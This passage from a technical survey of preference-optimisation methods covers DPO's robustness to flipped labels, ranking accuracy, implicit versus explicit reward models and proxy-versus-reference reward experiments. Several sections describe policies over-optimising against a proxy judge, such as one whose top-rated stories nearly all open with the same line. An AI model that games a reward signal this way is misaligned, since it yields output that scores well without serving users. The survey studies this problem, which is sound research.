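Simulations by Luo and colleagues show the difference in a simpler form. The reward is a direction in a space of features, and the error is the angle between the true and estimated directions. Under random flips, no correction changed DPO's average angle by more than about half a degree. In theory, such flips shrink the estimated reward without changing its direction, at least for normally distributed features. Luo and colleagues then tied the flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference and gave the features a skewed distribution. DPO's angle was 9 degrees with correct labels, and 16, 24, 37 and 58 degrees at flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Robust DPO did not reduce these angles, though it improved the estimated size of the reward.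 The best method, RW-DPO, reduced them by less than 3 degrees, and no method recovered the direction at a flip rate of 40%.

### How far the comparisons can be trusted

Experimenters often know more than a developer would. In the two-epoch comparison, the experimenters gave conservative and robust DPO the exact share of labels they had flipped. A developer with an ordinary dataset does not know this share, and even the experimenters' figure omits the errors that were already in the data. The linear simulations also used clean validation labels for tuning, which a developer may not have.

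Most comparisons also come from researchers testing their own method. GAPO, CompassDPO and PLC-DPO each perform best in the paper that introduced them, while the ranking of the older methods varies between papers. Dr. DPO does far better than plain DPO in Liu and colleagues' experiments. In those of Cho, Ahn and Yun, it averages 50.3% against plain DPO over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, which is practically a tie. These differences may come from the data or from how carefully each team tuned the methods it compared with its own.

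PLC-DPO is useful for checking this because a second team ran it. Cho, Ahn and Yun used it to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on data with flipped labels, and compared the result with DPO trained on clean labels, each for one epoch. PLC-DPO won 65.6% of comparisons at a flip rate of 10%, 71.3% at 20% and 61.9% at 30%. Each figure comes from a single run on the 80 questions of the Vicuna test set, and with so few questions, chance alone gives a 95% interval of about 11 points either side. The figures don't include plain DPO trained on flipped labels, so they don't show how much of the performance lost to flipped labels PLC-DPO recovered.

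Luo and colleagues used PLC-DPO's training recipe and code with 2,000 prompts. After one epoch with 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO won 32.6% of comparisons against their reference, while DPO trained on clean labels won 37.8%. This indirect comparison puts PLC-DPO slightly behind clean-label DPO, whereas the earlier result put it well ahead. The test prompts may explain part of the difference. The choice of judge also affects the results. On the Vicuna questions, a larger PLC-DPO model trained on clean labels won 76.9% of comparisons with DPO according to the Skywork reward model, but 61.3% according to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

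### Random flips and real disagreement

Random flipping is as likely to reverse the label on a pair with an obvious winner as on a pair of nearly equal responses. People disagree more often about close pairs, where a reversed label does less harm because neither response is much worse. Experiments with random flips may therefore overstate the damage from honest mistakes and understate the damage from a bias that annotators share.

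Some pairs have no correct label because neither response is better. Cho, Ahn and Yun simulated such pairs by replacing up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores. PLC-DPO's result against DPO trained on the same data rose from 8.3 to 18.5 points above an even result, which suggests that arbitrary labels on tied pairs harm DPO and that treating ties separately helps. They also applied the trained model to MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgements per pair. The average share that PLC-DPO assigned to a tie was 0.081 for pairs on which the annotators were unanimous, 0.090 where they diverged and 0.100 where most of them called it a tie. These averages are in the expected order, but the differences are small.

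Methods that correct labels individually may also suppress disagreement that a developer would want to keep. Suppose 60% of users prefer a detailed answer and 40% a brief one. A policy trained on their labels will favour detailed answers, and the labels from the 40% will then contradict the policy's preference. PLC-DPO or RW-DPO would tend to reduce the weight of those labels or reverse them, as if they were mistakes. An experiment with artificial flips cannot reveal this problem, because every label that differs from the original counts as wrong.

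## Ranking accuracy of trained models

In the experiments with flipped labels, accuracy on held-out pairs sometimes stayed level while the win rate fell by more than ten points. This may be partly because DPO reorders surprisingly few pairs, even when every label is correct.

### Accuracies of open models

Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of fourteen open language models, ten without preference training and four with it. The models ranged from GPT-2 to those with about 7 billion parameters, such as Llama 2 and Mistral. For each of six preference datasets, the researchers took a random sample of 1,000 examples and checked which response each model gave the higher probability.

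The table compares each preference-trained model with an earlier version of itself on two datasets. The first is Anthropic's helpfulness data. The second is Stanford Human Preferences, a set of Reddit replies in which a reply counts as better if it received more upvotes despite being posted later.

| Model | Anthropic, plain | Anthropic, per token | Reddit, plain | Reddit, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
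| Tulu 2, before and after | 46.7 → 46.1 | 51.8 → 51.4 | 23.4 → 23.4 | 44.4 → 45.3 |
| Zephyr, before and after | 46.2 → 46.5 | 49.5 → 50.9 | 23.5 → 23.4 | 43.9 → 42.5 |
| Llama 2, before and after | 46.3 → 46.2 | 52.1 → 52.0 | 23.8 → 23.1 | 44.9 → 43.9 |
| Gemma, before and after | 46.5 → 46.7 | 51.9 → 52.5 | 24.2 → 24.2 | 43.0 → 44.1 |

No figure changes by more than 1.5 points, even for Llama 2 and Gemma, where the earlier version is the pretrained model and the comparison therefore includes supervised fine-tuning. GPT-2, a far smaller and much older model, scores 23.9% on the Reddit pairs, about the same as the rest. Because such different models score so similarly, a simple feature of the pairs probably determines the result. Response length is the obvious candidate, since averaging over tokens raises the scores by about 20 points.

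The easiest dataset, Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, supports the same conclusion. Most of the 7-billion-parameter models order 92 to 95% of its pairs correctly by average log-probability, with or without preference training, so a high score on this dataset reflects the pairs more than the training.

These models probably did not train on most of the test pairs, but Zephyr's preference training used UltraFeedback. The share of UltraFeedback prompts for which its average log-probabilities put all four responses in the right order rose only from 2.7% to 3.5%, still below the 4.2% expected from random ordering.

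Training still had an effect. Meng and colleagues followed Zephyr's recipe with a Mistral model, and DPO raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 8.4% to 15.1%. Evidently a model can learn to write better answers while still giving the rejected answer the higher probability in most of a dataset's pairs.

### What perfect optimisation would achieve

DPO penalises distance from the reference model, so even a perfect optimiser would leave some pairs in the wrong order. To find out how many, Chen and colleagues derived an idealised ranking accuracy. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of raters who prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$. At the optimum, the policy's implied preference probability equals $\alpha$, so the implicit reward margin is $\log(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$. Dividing that margin by $\beta$ and adding the reference model's log-ratio gives

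$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which this ratio is greater than 1.

Suppose the reference model favours the rejected response by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and $\beta = 0.1$. If 80% of raters prefer the chosen response, the last factor is $4^{10}$, or about a million, and the optimum makes the chosen response about 48 times as likely as the rejected one. With 70% agreement, the factor is only about 4,800, and the chosen response is still only 0.22 times as likely as the rejected one. In general, if the reference model favours the rejected response by a factor of $e^c$, the optimum corrects the order only when $\alpha$, the share of raters who prefer the chosen response, exceeds $\sigma(\beta c)$,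 which is 73% in this example.

Chen and colleagues applied the formula to validation pairs from AlpacaFarm, a dataset with four human votes per pair. They did not know every model's $\beta$, so they tried 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10. The table gives the median idealised accuracy, with the range in brackets.

| Model | Plain, observed | Plain, idealised | Per token, observed | Per token, idealised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
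| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% (90–100) | 54% | 98% (86–100) |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% (91–100) | 53% | 97% (87–100) |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% (67–100) | 54% | 73% (73–97) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% (91–100) | 53% | 97% (87–100) |

The observed accuracies are 19 to 59 points below the medians. Chen and colleagues call this difference the alignment gap.

The idealised figures, especially the plain ones, need some caution. A smaller $\beta$ can only raise the idealised accuracy, so each minimum occurs at $\beta = 10$. At that value, even a unanimous vote, which the researchers count as 99.9% agreement, only doubles the probability ratio ($999^{0.1} \approx 2$). Zephyr's starting model orders only about 42% of these pairs correctly. For the idealised accuracy to reach 90%, the two probabilities in most of the wrongly ordered pairs would have to be within a factor of two of each other,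 which is hard to believe for whole responses. The per-token figures are numerically more plausible, but DPO's optimum determines the ratio of total probabilities, so the formula does not strictly apply to per-token averages.

A large gap is still likely at the values of $\beta$ that developers use. With $\beta = 0.01$, the optimum would overcome a lead of about $e^{110}$ if three of the four raters agreed, and about $e^{691}$ if all four did. The idealised model is optimal for the test pairs themselves, whereas the real models were trained on other data, so the gap reflects both incomplete optimisation and imperfect generalisation.

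### Why DPO leaves wrong orders in place

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's preference data, using three seeds for each, and tracked 1,000 training pairs. At the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model misranked. The loss had fallen steadily, mainly because the margins grew on pairs that were already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the models had begun to overfit.

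If a model starts with 46% of pairs in the right order and training corrects a tenth of the others, its accuracy rises to only about 51%, or less if training also reverses some pairs that were in the right order.

The DPO loss treats a pair in the wrong order like any other, since every implicit reward margin starts at zero. Every pair therefore starts with a loss of 0.69 and a gradient weight of 0.5. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model makes the rejected response $e^c$ times as likely as the chosen one, the pair reaches the right order only when its loss falls to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. The next table illustrates this result for $\beta = 0.1$.

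| Rejected response's lead, $c$ | Margin needed | Loss needed | Gradient weight at that margin | Rater agreement needed at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 73% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 99.995% |

For a lead of 50, the gradient from the pair has nearly vanished by the time the order changes. A developer who stops training at the lowest validation loss will usually stop well before the order changes.

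Leads can be far larger. In one of the pairs that Chen and colleagues list as hard to learn, a user thanks the model for its advice on private internet connections. The chosen response is a long paragraph of further tips, and the rejected response is "You're welcome." The short reply's log-probability is 458 higher. At the best checkpoint, the loss on this pair averaged 3.05 over three seeds, well above its starting value, so training had on average widened the short reply's lead. In another hard pair, one response is a long list of bath toys and the other is a short paragraph about one of them. The hard pairs are generally much longer, which again suggests that plain ranking accuracy partly measures length.

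A different loss does not necessarily solve the problem. IPO trains the model to increase the log-probability difference between the chosen and rejected responses by a fixed amount, $1/(2\tau)$, relative to the reference model. With $\tau = 0.1$ that increase is 5, so if the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability more than 5 higher than the chosen one, the trained model still ranks the pair incorrectly when its IPO loss is zero.

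### When accuracy follows the win rate

Chen and colleagues observed the reversal mentioned earlier, in which accuracy keeps rising while the win rate falls, when they trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO. They measured the win rate by having GPT-4 judge 500 responses to training prompts. The reversal began once the model's parameters had moved some distance from their starting values. The loss on test pairs was still decreasing, so a developer watching for ordinary overfitting would have missed the change.

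In a second experiment, the researchers multiplied the reference model's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a factor $\kappa$, using nine values from 0 to 2 (ordinary DPO has $\kappa = 1$). At $\kappa = 0$, the loss no longer depends on the reference model, and the loss on a pair is below 0.69 exactly when the trained model ranks the pair correctly. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when $\kappa$ was 1.25 or more, but not across the smaller values. The researchers suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining, but they did not test this directly.

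Later work has adopted ranking accuracy with this restriction. *AMaPO* (2025), which proposes a preference loss with a margin adapted to each pair, uses it as its main analysis tool and says it predicts performance within a certain range of KL divergence. The paper also treats the sign of a method's own score difference as equivalent to plain ranking accuracy for most DPO-family methods. This equivalence fails for SimPO when a pair's responses differ enough in length.

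Other evidence casts doubt on accuracy as a guide even among models of the same size. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method whose loss on a pair is zero once the pair's margin reaches a set value. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each combination of model size and method, for a total of 63 settings. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

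For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation across model sizes, because larger models both fitted the preference data better and wrote better summaries, but it showed none within a single size. Reward accuracy would therefore have been little help in choosing between checkpoints of one model. Training loss predicted the win rate no better.

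The win rate depended much more on how far the policy had moved. As the KL divergence increased, the win rate first rose and then fell, a pattern that researchers call over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL divergence}},$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the method and the model. It peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. This formula came from earlier work on reinforcement learning with a reward model, and its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data support a hump but not this particular formula.

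In most runs with a weak divergence penalty, the win rate peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model's win rate declined soonest, while that of the largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all. Correcting for length changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate but did not remove the decline.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to responses outside the dataset, like the missing response C in the earlier counterexample. They add that contradictory labels allow this even when the loss is at its minimum. If one label prefers A to B, another prefers B to A and the reference model rates both equally, any policy that gives A and B equal probability minimises the DPO loss, whether A and B have half the probability each or C has nearly all of it. Ranking accuracy is the same in both cases, though the models' output would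 be completely different. Repeated labels on the same pair would produce such contradictions whenever raters disagree or some labels are wrong.

### SimPO's reward accuracy

Meng and colleagues found that SimPO had higher reward accuracy than DPO on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. This lead could in principle come from how the starting model already ranked the responses, since only SimPO's reward includes that ranking. The results for open models suggest that this advantage is small, because before preference training they ranked only about 40 to 60% of human preference pairs correctly by average log-probability. Most of SimPO's accuracy therefore probably comes from training.

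This fits the SimPO loss, which gives the most weight to wrongly ordered pairs from the first step. The low accuracies of the open models therefore come from training with a loss that rewards changes relative to a reference model and then measuring accuracy without that model, not from preference training in general.

On held-out responses, SimPO's average log-probabilities also correlated less with length than DPO's did (Spearman correlations of 0.34 and 0.59). When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length from SimPO, the correlation rose to 0.82, and the model typically gave the chosen response a lower reward than the rejected one when the chosen response was shorter. On Mistral-7B, the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%.

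In the main comparison, the method with the higher reward accuracy also had the higher win rate. But that win rate may be due more to how the method handles length than to its reward accuracy. A larger target margin can raise reward accuracy while lowering the win rate, and removing the margin lowered the win rate only to 16.8%.

### Reward accuracy on unfamiliar data

A preference-trained model can also act as a labeller, through its implicit reward. Its accuracy on data unlike the training set then matters in its own right. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implicit reward with explicit reward models, which add a scoring layer to a language model. They trained both kinds on the same data, starting from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model learned from one dataset and was then tested on held-out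 pairs from it and on five other datasets. Averaged over the three models, the accuracies were:

| Training data | Implicit, same dataset | Explicit, same dataset | Implicit, other datasets | Explicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human votes) | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Anthropic (human labels) | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4 labels) | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |
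| Average | 76.7 | 76.6 | 63.5 | 66.3 |

The implicit and explicit rewards are equally accurate on data like their training data. On the other datasets, the implicit reward is about 3 points less accurate on average, and the largest gap Lin and colleagues report is 7 points. These figures are differences between the two rewards, although Lin and colleagues describe them as drops in accuracy. Moving to the other datasets lowers the accuracy of both rewards far more, by about 13 points for the implicit reward and 10 for the explicit one. Part of that loss may be unavoidable, because the datasets record the preferences of different labellers.

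In experiments with Gemma-2B, Lin and colleagues then changed either the source of the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or the model that wrote the responses. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit reward model in both cases, but it did better in some other tests. After training on Chatbot Arena, for example, it averaged 60.1% on RewardBench, a varied collection of test pairs, compared with 56.3% for the explicit reward model.

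The difference also affected the quality of trained models. Lin and colleagues had a DPO-trained Gemma-2B model write eight responses to each new prompt. They then used either the explicit or the implicit reward model to pick the best and worst responses for further training. After two rounds, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one. This is a single comparison on a small model, without a measure of random variation.

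Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained implicit and explicit rewards on UltraFeedback, starting from six newer models of the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with three seeds each. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit reward when the researchers paraphrased the test responses or translated them into another language, but it did as well or better on two mathematics datasets and one code dataset.

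Their explanation starts with how each reward is computed. An explicit reward model scores a response from its hidden representation, the network's internal summary of the text, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the reward for one wording may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it.

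In Lin and colleagues' tests, a Gemma-2B model trained on UltraFeedback scored 71.7% on RewardBench's reasoning questions with the implicit reward and 83.0% with the explicit one, whereas Razin and colleagues found no such disadvantage for the implicit reward on mathematics and code. In both studies, though, the size and direction of the difference depend on what has changed in the data, so a single figure for accuracy on unfamiliar data can mislead.

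Razin and colleagues also show that a model can rank answers accurately without being able to generate correct ones. They trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward ordered 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit reward's 98.0%. Yet the same model never produced a correct route when asked to write one, even for the networks in its training data.

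They prove that an implicit reward can place every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If correct answers had a total probability of $10^{-20}$ before training, they could still have a total probability of only about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ afterwards, even with a reward accuracy of 100%.

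Razin and colleagues test newer models but measure the order of rewards, so their results do not show whether the low plain ranking accuracies from 2024 still hold. The formula behind the 2024 results applies to any model trained with DPO, but newer models may start with more or fewer pairs in the wrong order, and those pairs may be wrong by a different amount.

### Ranking accuracy as a sign of robustness

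The idealised formula shows why a stable ranking accuracy is weak evidence of robustness to wrong labels. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that 80% of raters prefer the chosen response in each of two pairs. In one pair, the reference model gives the chosen response $e^{10}$ times the probability of the rejected response, and in the other it does the reverse. Randomly flipping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels reduces the recorded agreement from $0.8$ to $0.8 - 0.6\varepsilon$ in both pairs.

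The pair that starts in the wrong order needs 73% recorded agreement to be corrected, so a flip rate above about 11.5% prevents the correction. The pair that starts in the right order stays that way until recorded agreement falls below 27%, which would take a flip rate of about 88%. The raters and the loss are the same in both cases, so the second pair appears almost immune to wrong labels only because the starting model already ranked it correctly.

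In practice, DPO training stops far short of this optimum and reorders few pairs, which makes plain ranking accuracy even less responsive. If a model starts at 46%, a fall from 50% to 48% removes half the gain from training. A study that reports ranking accuracy should therefore include the starting model's score, and preferably separate counts of the pairs that moved into and out of the right order, as Chen and colleagues did.

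Reward accuracy avoids part of this problem for DPO, because every implicit reward margin starts at zero. It responds more directly to the labels, and a sharp fall on clean test pairs is good evidence that corrupted data changed what the model learned. A stable score is less informative, since margins can shrink without changing sign. The policy may also have changed on responses outside the test pairs, as in the example with response C.

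Low ranking accuracy is also ambiguous because it can result from long chosen responses, a strong penalty for moving away from the reference model, or labels that the model failed to learn. Only the last of these concerns the quality of the training data. New responses from the trained models are a more direct test of whether users will notice a change in the labels.

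## Experiments with a proxy reward and a hidden reference reward

To tell whether a change of labeller made a model better or worse, researchers need a measure of quality that is independent of the training labels. Human judgements would work, but collecting them for every version of every model is rarely practical, so many researchers simulate the problem. They train the policy on a proxy reward and use a hidden reference reward, which they treat as the true measure of quality, only to grade the result.

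Leo Gao and colleagues made this design well known in 2022. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) summarise the result in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's score kept rising, while the reference score rose and then fell. Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in win rate for DPO, although DPO trains no separate reward model.

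The reference reward can score any number of responses, so regret is easy to calculate. But the reference is usually a trained model with its own faults, and a proxy that shares those faults will look better than it is.

### Two kinds of judge in online DPO

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report the closest test for DPO, which uses creative writing. To build a reference judge, they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. They then used it to relabel about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and trained smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels.

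They trained two kinds of judge at each size. They trained the direct judge, which names the better story immediately, by supervised fine-tuning on the reference verdicts. They trained the reasoning judge, which writes out its reasoning first, by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. During online DPO, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancelled out, they dropped the pair from training.

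Every ten steps, the researchers saved a set of the policy's stories for the reference judge to compare. They used these comparisons to calculate Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% chance of winning and a 400-point lead to about 91%.

On the fixed pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often than the direct judges did at every size. But training with the direct judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The table compares the highest rating each policy reached, and its last column converts the difference in ratings into the chance that the reference judge would prefer the policy trained with the direct judge.

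| Policy size | Judge size | Direct judge's lead in Elo (95% interval) | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

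Five of the eight intervals exclude zero. The intervals come from resampling the recorded comparisons, with one training run per judge and setting, so they don't include variation between runs. The settings are also not fully independent, because the same two 4B judges appear in four of them.

### A late reversal

Raychev and colleagues also compared their 4B judges with untrained versions of the same models, using a 4B policy throughout. The policy trained by the direct judge peaked at 961 Elo and the one trained by the reasoning judge at 803. With untrained judges, the peaks were 476 for the direct judge and 542 for the reasoning judge. These ratings come from a separate set of comparisons and are not on the same scale as those in the table, where the policy trained by the 4B direct judge peaked at 1,488.

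Between steps 320 and 460, the rating of the reasoning judge's policy by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its reference rating fell from its peak of 803 to 501. By then it was below the policy trained with the untrained reasoning judge, which was at 542. This is the pattern Gao and colleagues described, here with DPO.

The evidence is stronger for the fall in ratings than for the reversal in the policies' ranking. At step 450, only ten steps earlier, the trained judge's policy was still ahead by 577 to 414. Ratings move by around 100 points between neighbouring measurements, so they are too unstable to establish which policy was better at the end. Across the eight matched settings, ratings fell by an average of 130 points between their peak and the last measurement with reasoning judges, and by 60 with direct judges.

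More training can make a judge more accurate without making it a better labeller. In a shorter experiment, Raychev and colleagues used seven checkpoints of the 4B reasoning judge. The checkpoint from step 250 produced a better policy than the one from step 300, even though it agreed with the reference less often on a fixed set of pairs (79.2% versus 82.3%).

### Other explanations for the direct judges' lead

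The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Among the untrained judges, the reasoning version produced the higher peak. This makes it less likely that reasoning before a verdict is itself harmful, and more likely that the training method matters.

The reference judge also resembles the direct judges in that it comes from the same Qwen3 family, answers without reasoning and was trained by supervised fine-tuning. All the judges were trained on human-written stories, but during online DPO they compare stories written by a model that is changing. If the direct judges and the reference judge make the same errors on this unfamiliar text, those errors could account for part of the direct judges' lead. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it.

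A second judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compared the best-rated versions of the policies. It preferred the direct judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%. The count was 17 of 40 with 4B judges and 25 of 40 with 14B judges. This doesn't establish which policy is better, but the ratings in the table imply that the direct judge's policy should win about three in four comparisons, which is well above the interval. Choosing each policy's highest rating probably exaggerates the lead somewhat, but the second judge still seems to find a much smaller difference than the reference judge does.

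A policy can also have a high reference rating despite an obvious fault. With a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best-rated policy began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories for one prompt cannot detect that nearly every other story opens the same way.

### Larger judges and weaker penalties

The judge's size made a clearer difference than its format. With a 4B policy, direct judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters led to peaks of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719, so making the judge larger than the policy still helped. Reasoning judges improved less consistently with size, and the 8B judge did slightly better than the 14B one (1,507 and 1,451).

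The best judge may also depend on the policy and on how long training runs. With a 4B reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their peak at the end of training, but the 4B policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8B policy at about step 130. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, although the experiment did not examine what they learned.

With a direct judge, lowering DPO's $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak reference rating from 357 to 1,122. A weaker penalty on distance from the starting model therefore helped over the range tested, whereas Rafailov and colleagues saw early declines in offline DPO. Online training may tolerate more movement away from the starting model because the judge labels new responses as the policy changes, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

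### Accuracy and regret in best-of-n selection and PPO

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* examined many more pairs of proxy and reference, but without DPO. The researchers trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a mixture of eight public preference datasets, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Using each model in turn as the reference for the other nine gave 90 pairs. The flips were nested, so training sets with 10% and 15% of labels flipped disagreed on 5% of the labels.

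They used each reward model in two ways. Best-of-n selection draws $n$ responses from a language model, without training it, and keeps the one with the highest reward. Here $n$ was 1,280. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method, so it samples responses from the policy and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. They ran PPO without a KL penalty.

Because the KL divergence is hard to hold fixed in practice, the researchers used the same settings for every reward model and measured the share of the possible gain that the proxy achieved:

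$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{direct}})-J(\pi_0)}.$$

As before, $J$ is the average reference reward, and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. For example, the ratio is 0.6 if the starting policy scores 1, training on the reference reward raises the score to 3, and training on the proxy raises it to 2.2. The paper calls this the normalised drop ratio, although a higher value means less regret.

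The researchers measured each proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, with the reference model deciding which response was better, and correlated it with this ratio:

| Measure of the relation | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The paper calls the relation weak, which seems harsh for a correlation of 0.75, but the relation is too loose for choosing between similar reward models. Squaring the Pearson correlations shows that accuracy accounts for 57% of the variation in the ratio for best-of-n and 41% for PPO. The mean reciprocal rank shows that picking the most accurate proxy often meant missing the best policy. It would be 1 if that proxy always produced the best policy and 0.5 if it always produced the second best.

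These proxies differed only in their flipped labels, and real ones may be harder to tell apart. When the researchers instead trained reward models on different amounts of the data, accuracy was a much weaker predictor of regret.

### A simple model of noise

A short calculation gives the relation one would expect if proxy errors were pure noise. Suppose the proxy equals the reference reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with a given proxy score, the average reference reward is then a fixed fraction $d$ of that score. The paper solves for the link between $d$ and accuracy numerically, but it also has an exact form. If $a$ is the accuracy on random pairs,

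$$d = \cos^2(\pi a),$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14 and not the policy. At an accuracy of 75%, half of any gain in proxy reward is real. At 65% only about a fifth is real, and at 90% about nine tenths.

In this model, proxies of equal accuracy always give equal results, and a higher proxy score always means a higher reference score on average. Neither held in the experiments. When the reference was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, stronger best-of-n selection rarely lowered the reference score. When the reference was the model trained with 15% of labels flipped, selection with nearly every proxy eventually lowered the score, even when the proxy was about as accurate as those in the first case. Some of the errors must therefore have been systematic, so selecting for a high proxy score also selected for errors.

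### Better test sets for a proxy

The researchers then changed the test set to see whether accuracy would predict regret better. The table gives Spearman correlations.

| Responses used to test the reward model | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench pairs | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pairs written by the model being optimised | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Two sampled responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
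| Five per prompt, accuracy over all pairs | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Five per prompt, Chatterjee's rank correlation | 0.677 | 0.688 |

Five responses per prompt were only slightly better than two, and for best-of-n none of the new test sets matched the original pairs. Part of the improvement came from having more labels. When the number of comparisons was fixed, extra responses helped a little for best-of-n and made no clear difference for PPO.

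The quality of the responses mattered more than which model wrote them. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted regret best when the chosen response ranked in the middle and the rejected response ranked low. For PPO, it predicted regret best when the chosen response ranked high and the rejected response ranked in the middle. The paper suggests that this is because PPO pushes the policy further, so the proxy has to distinguish good responses from very good ones.

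With best-of-n, accuracy predicted the gain better when both were measured on the same kind of prompt. The share of the possible gain achieved on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics, but only 0.24 with accuracy on code. With PPO, accuracy on mathematics barely predicted the gain even on mathematics prompts (a correlation of 0.15), perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes the responses to others.

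Small differences between these correlations are weak evidence, particularly for PPO. In a follow-up with the same reward models and again no KL penalty, the Spearman correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.61 before. A moderate penalty raised it to 0.67, but the most accurate proxy produced the best policy less often.

### Reward variance

In policy-gradient training, proxies with equal accuracy can produce unequal results partly because accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, whereas the gradient also depends on the distances between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this through reward variance, the variance of a proxy's scores over the responses that the current policy generates for a prompt. If the proxy gives all the likely responses almost the same score, the gradient is close to zero, even if the proxy ranks them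 perfectly.

In an invented example, a policy nearly always writes response A or B:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Reference reward | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 1 |
| Proxy reward | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 1 |

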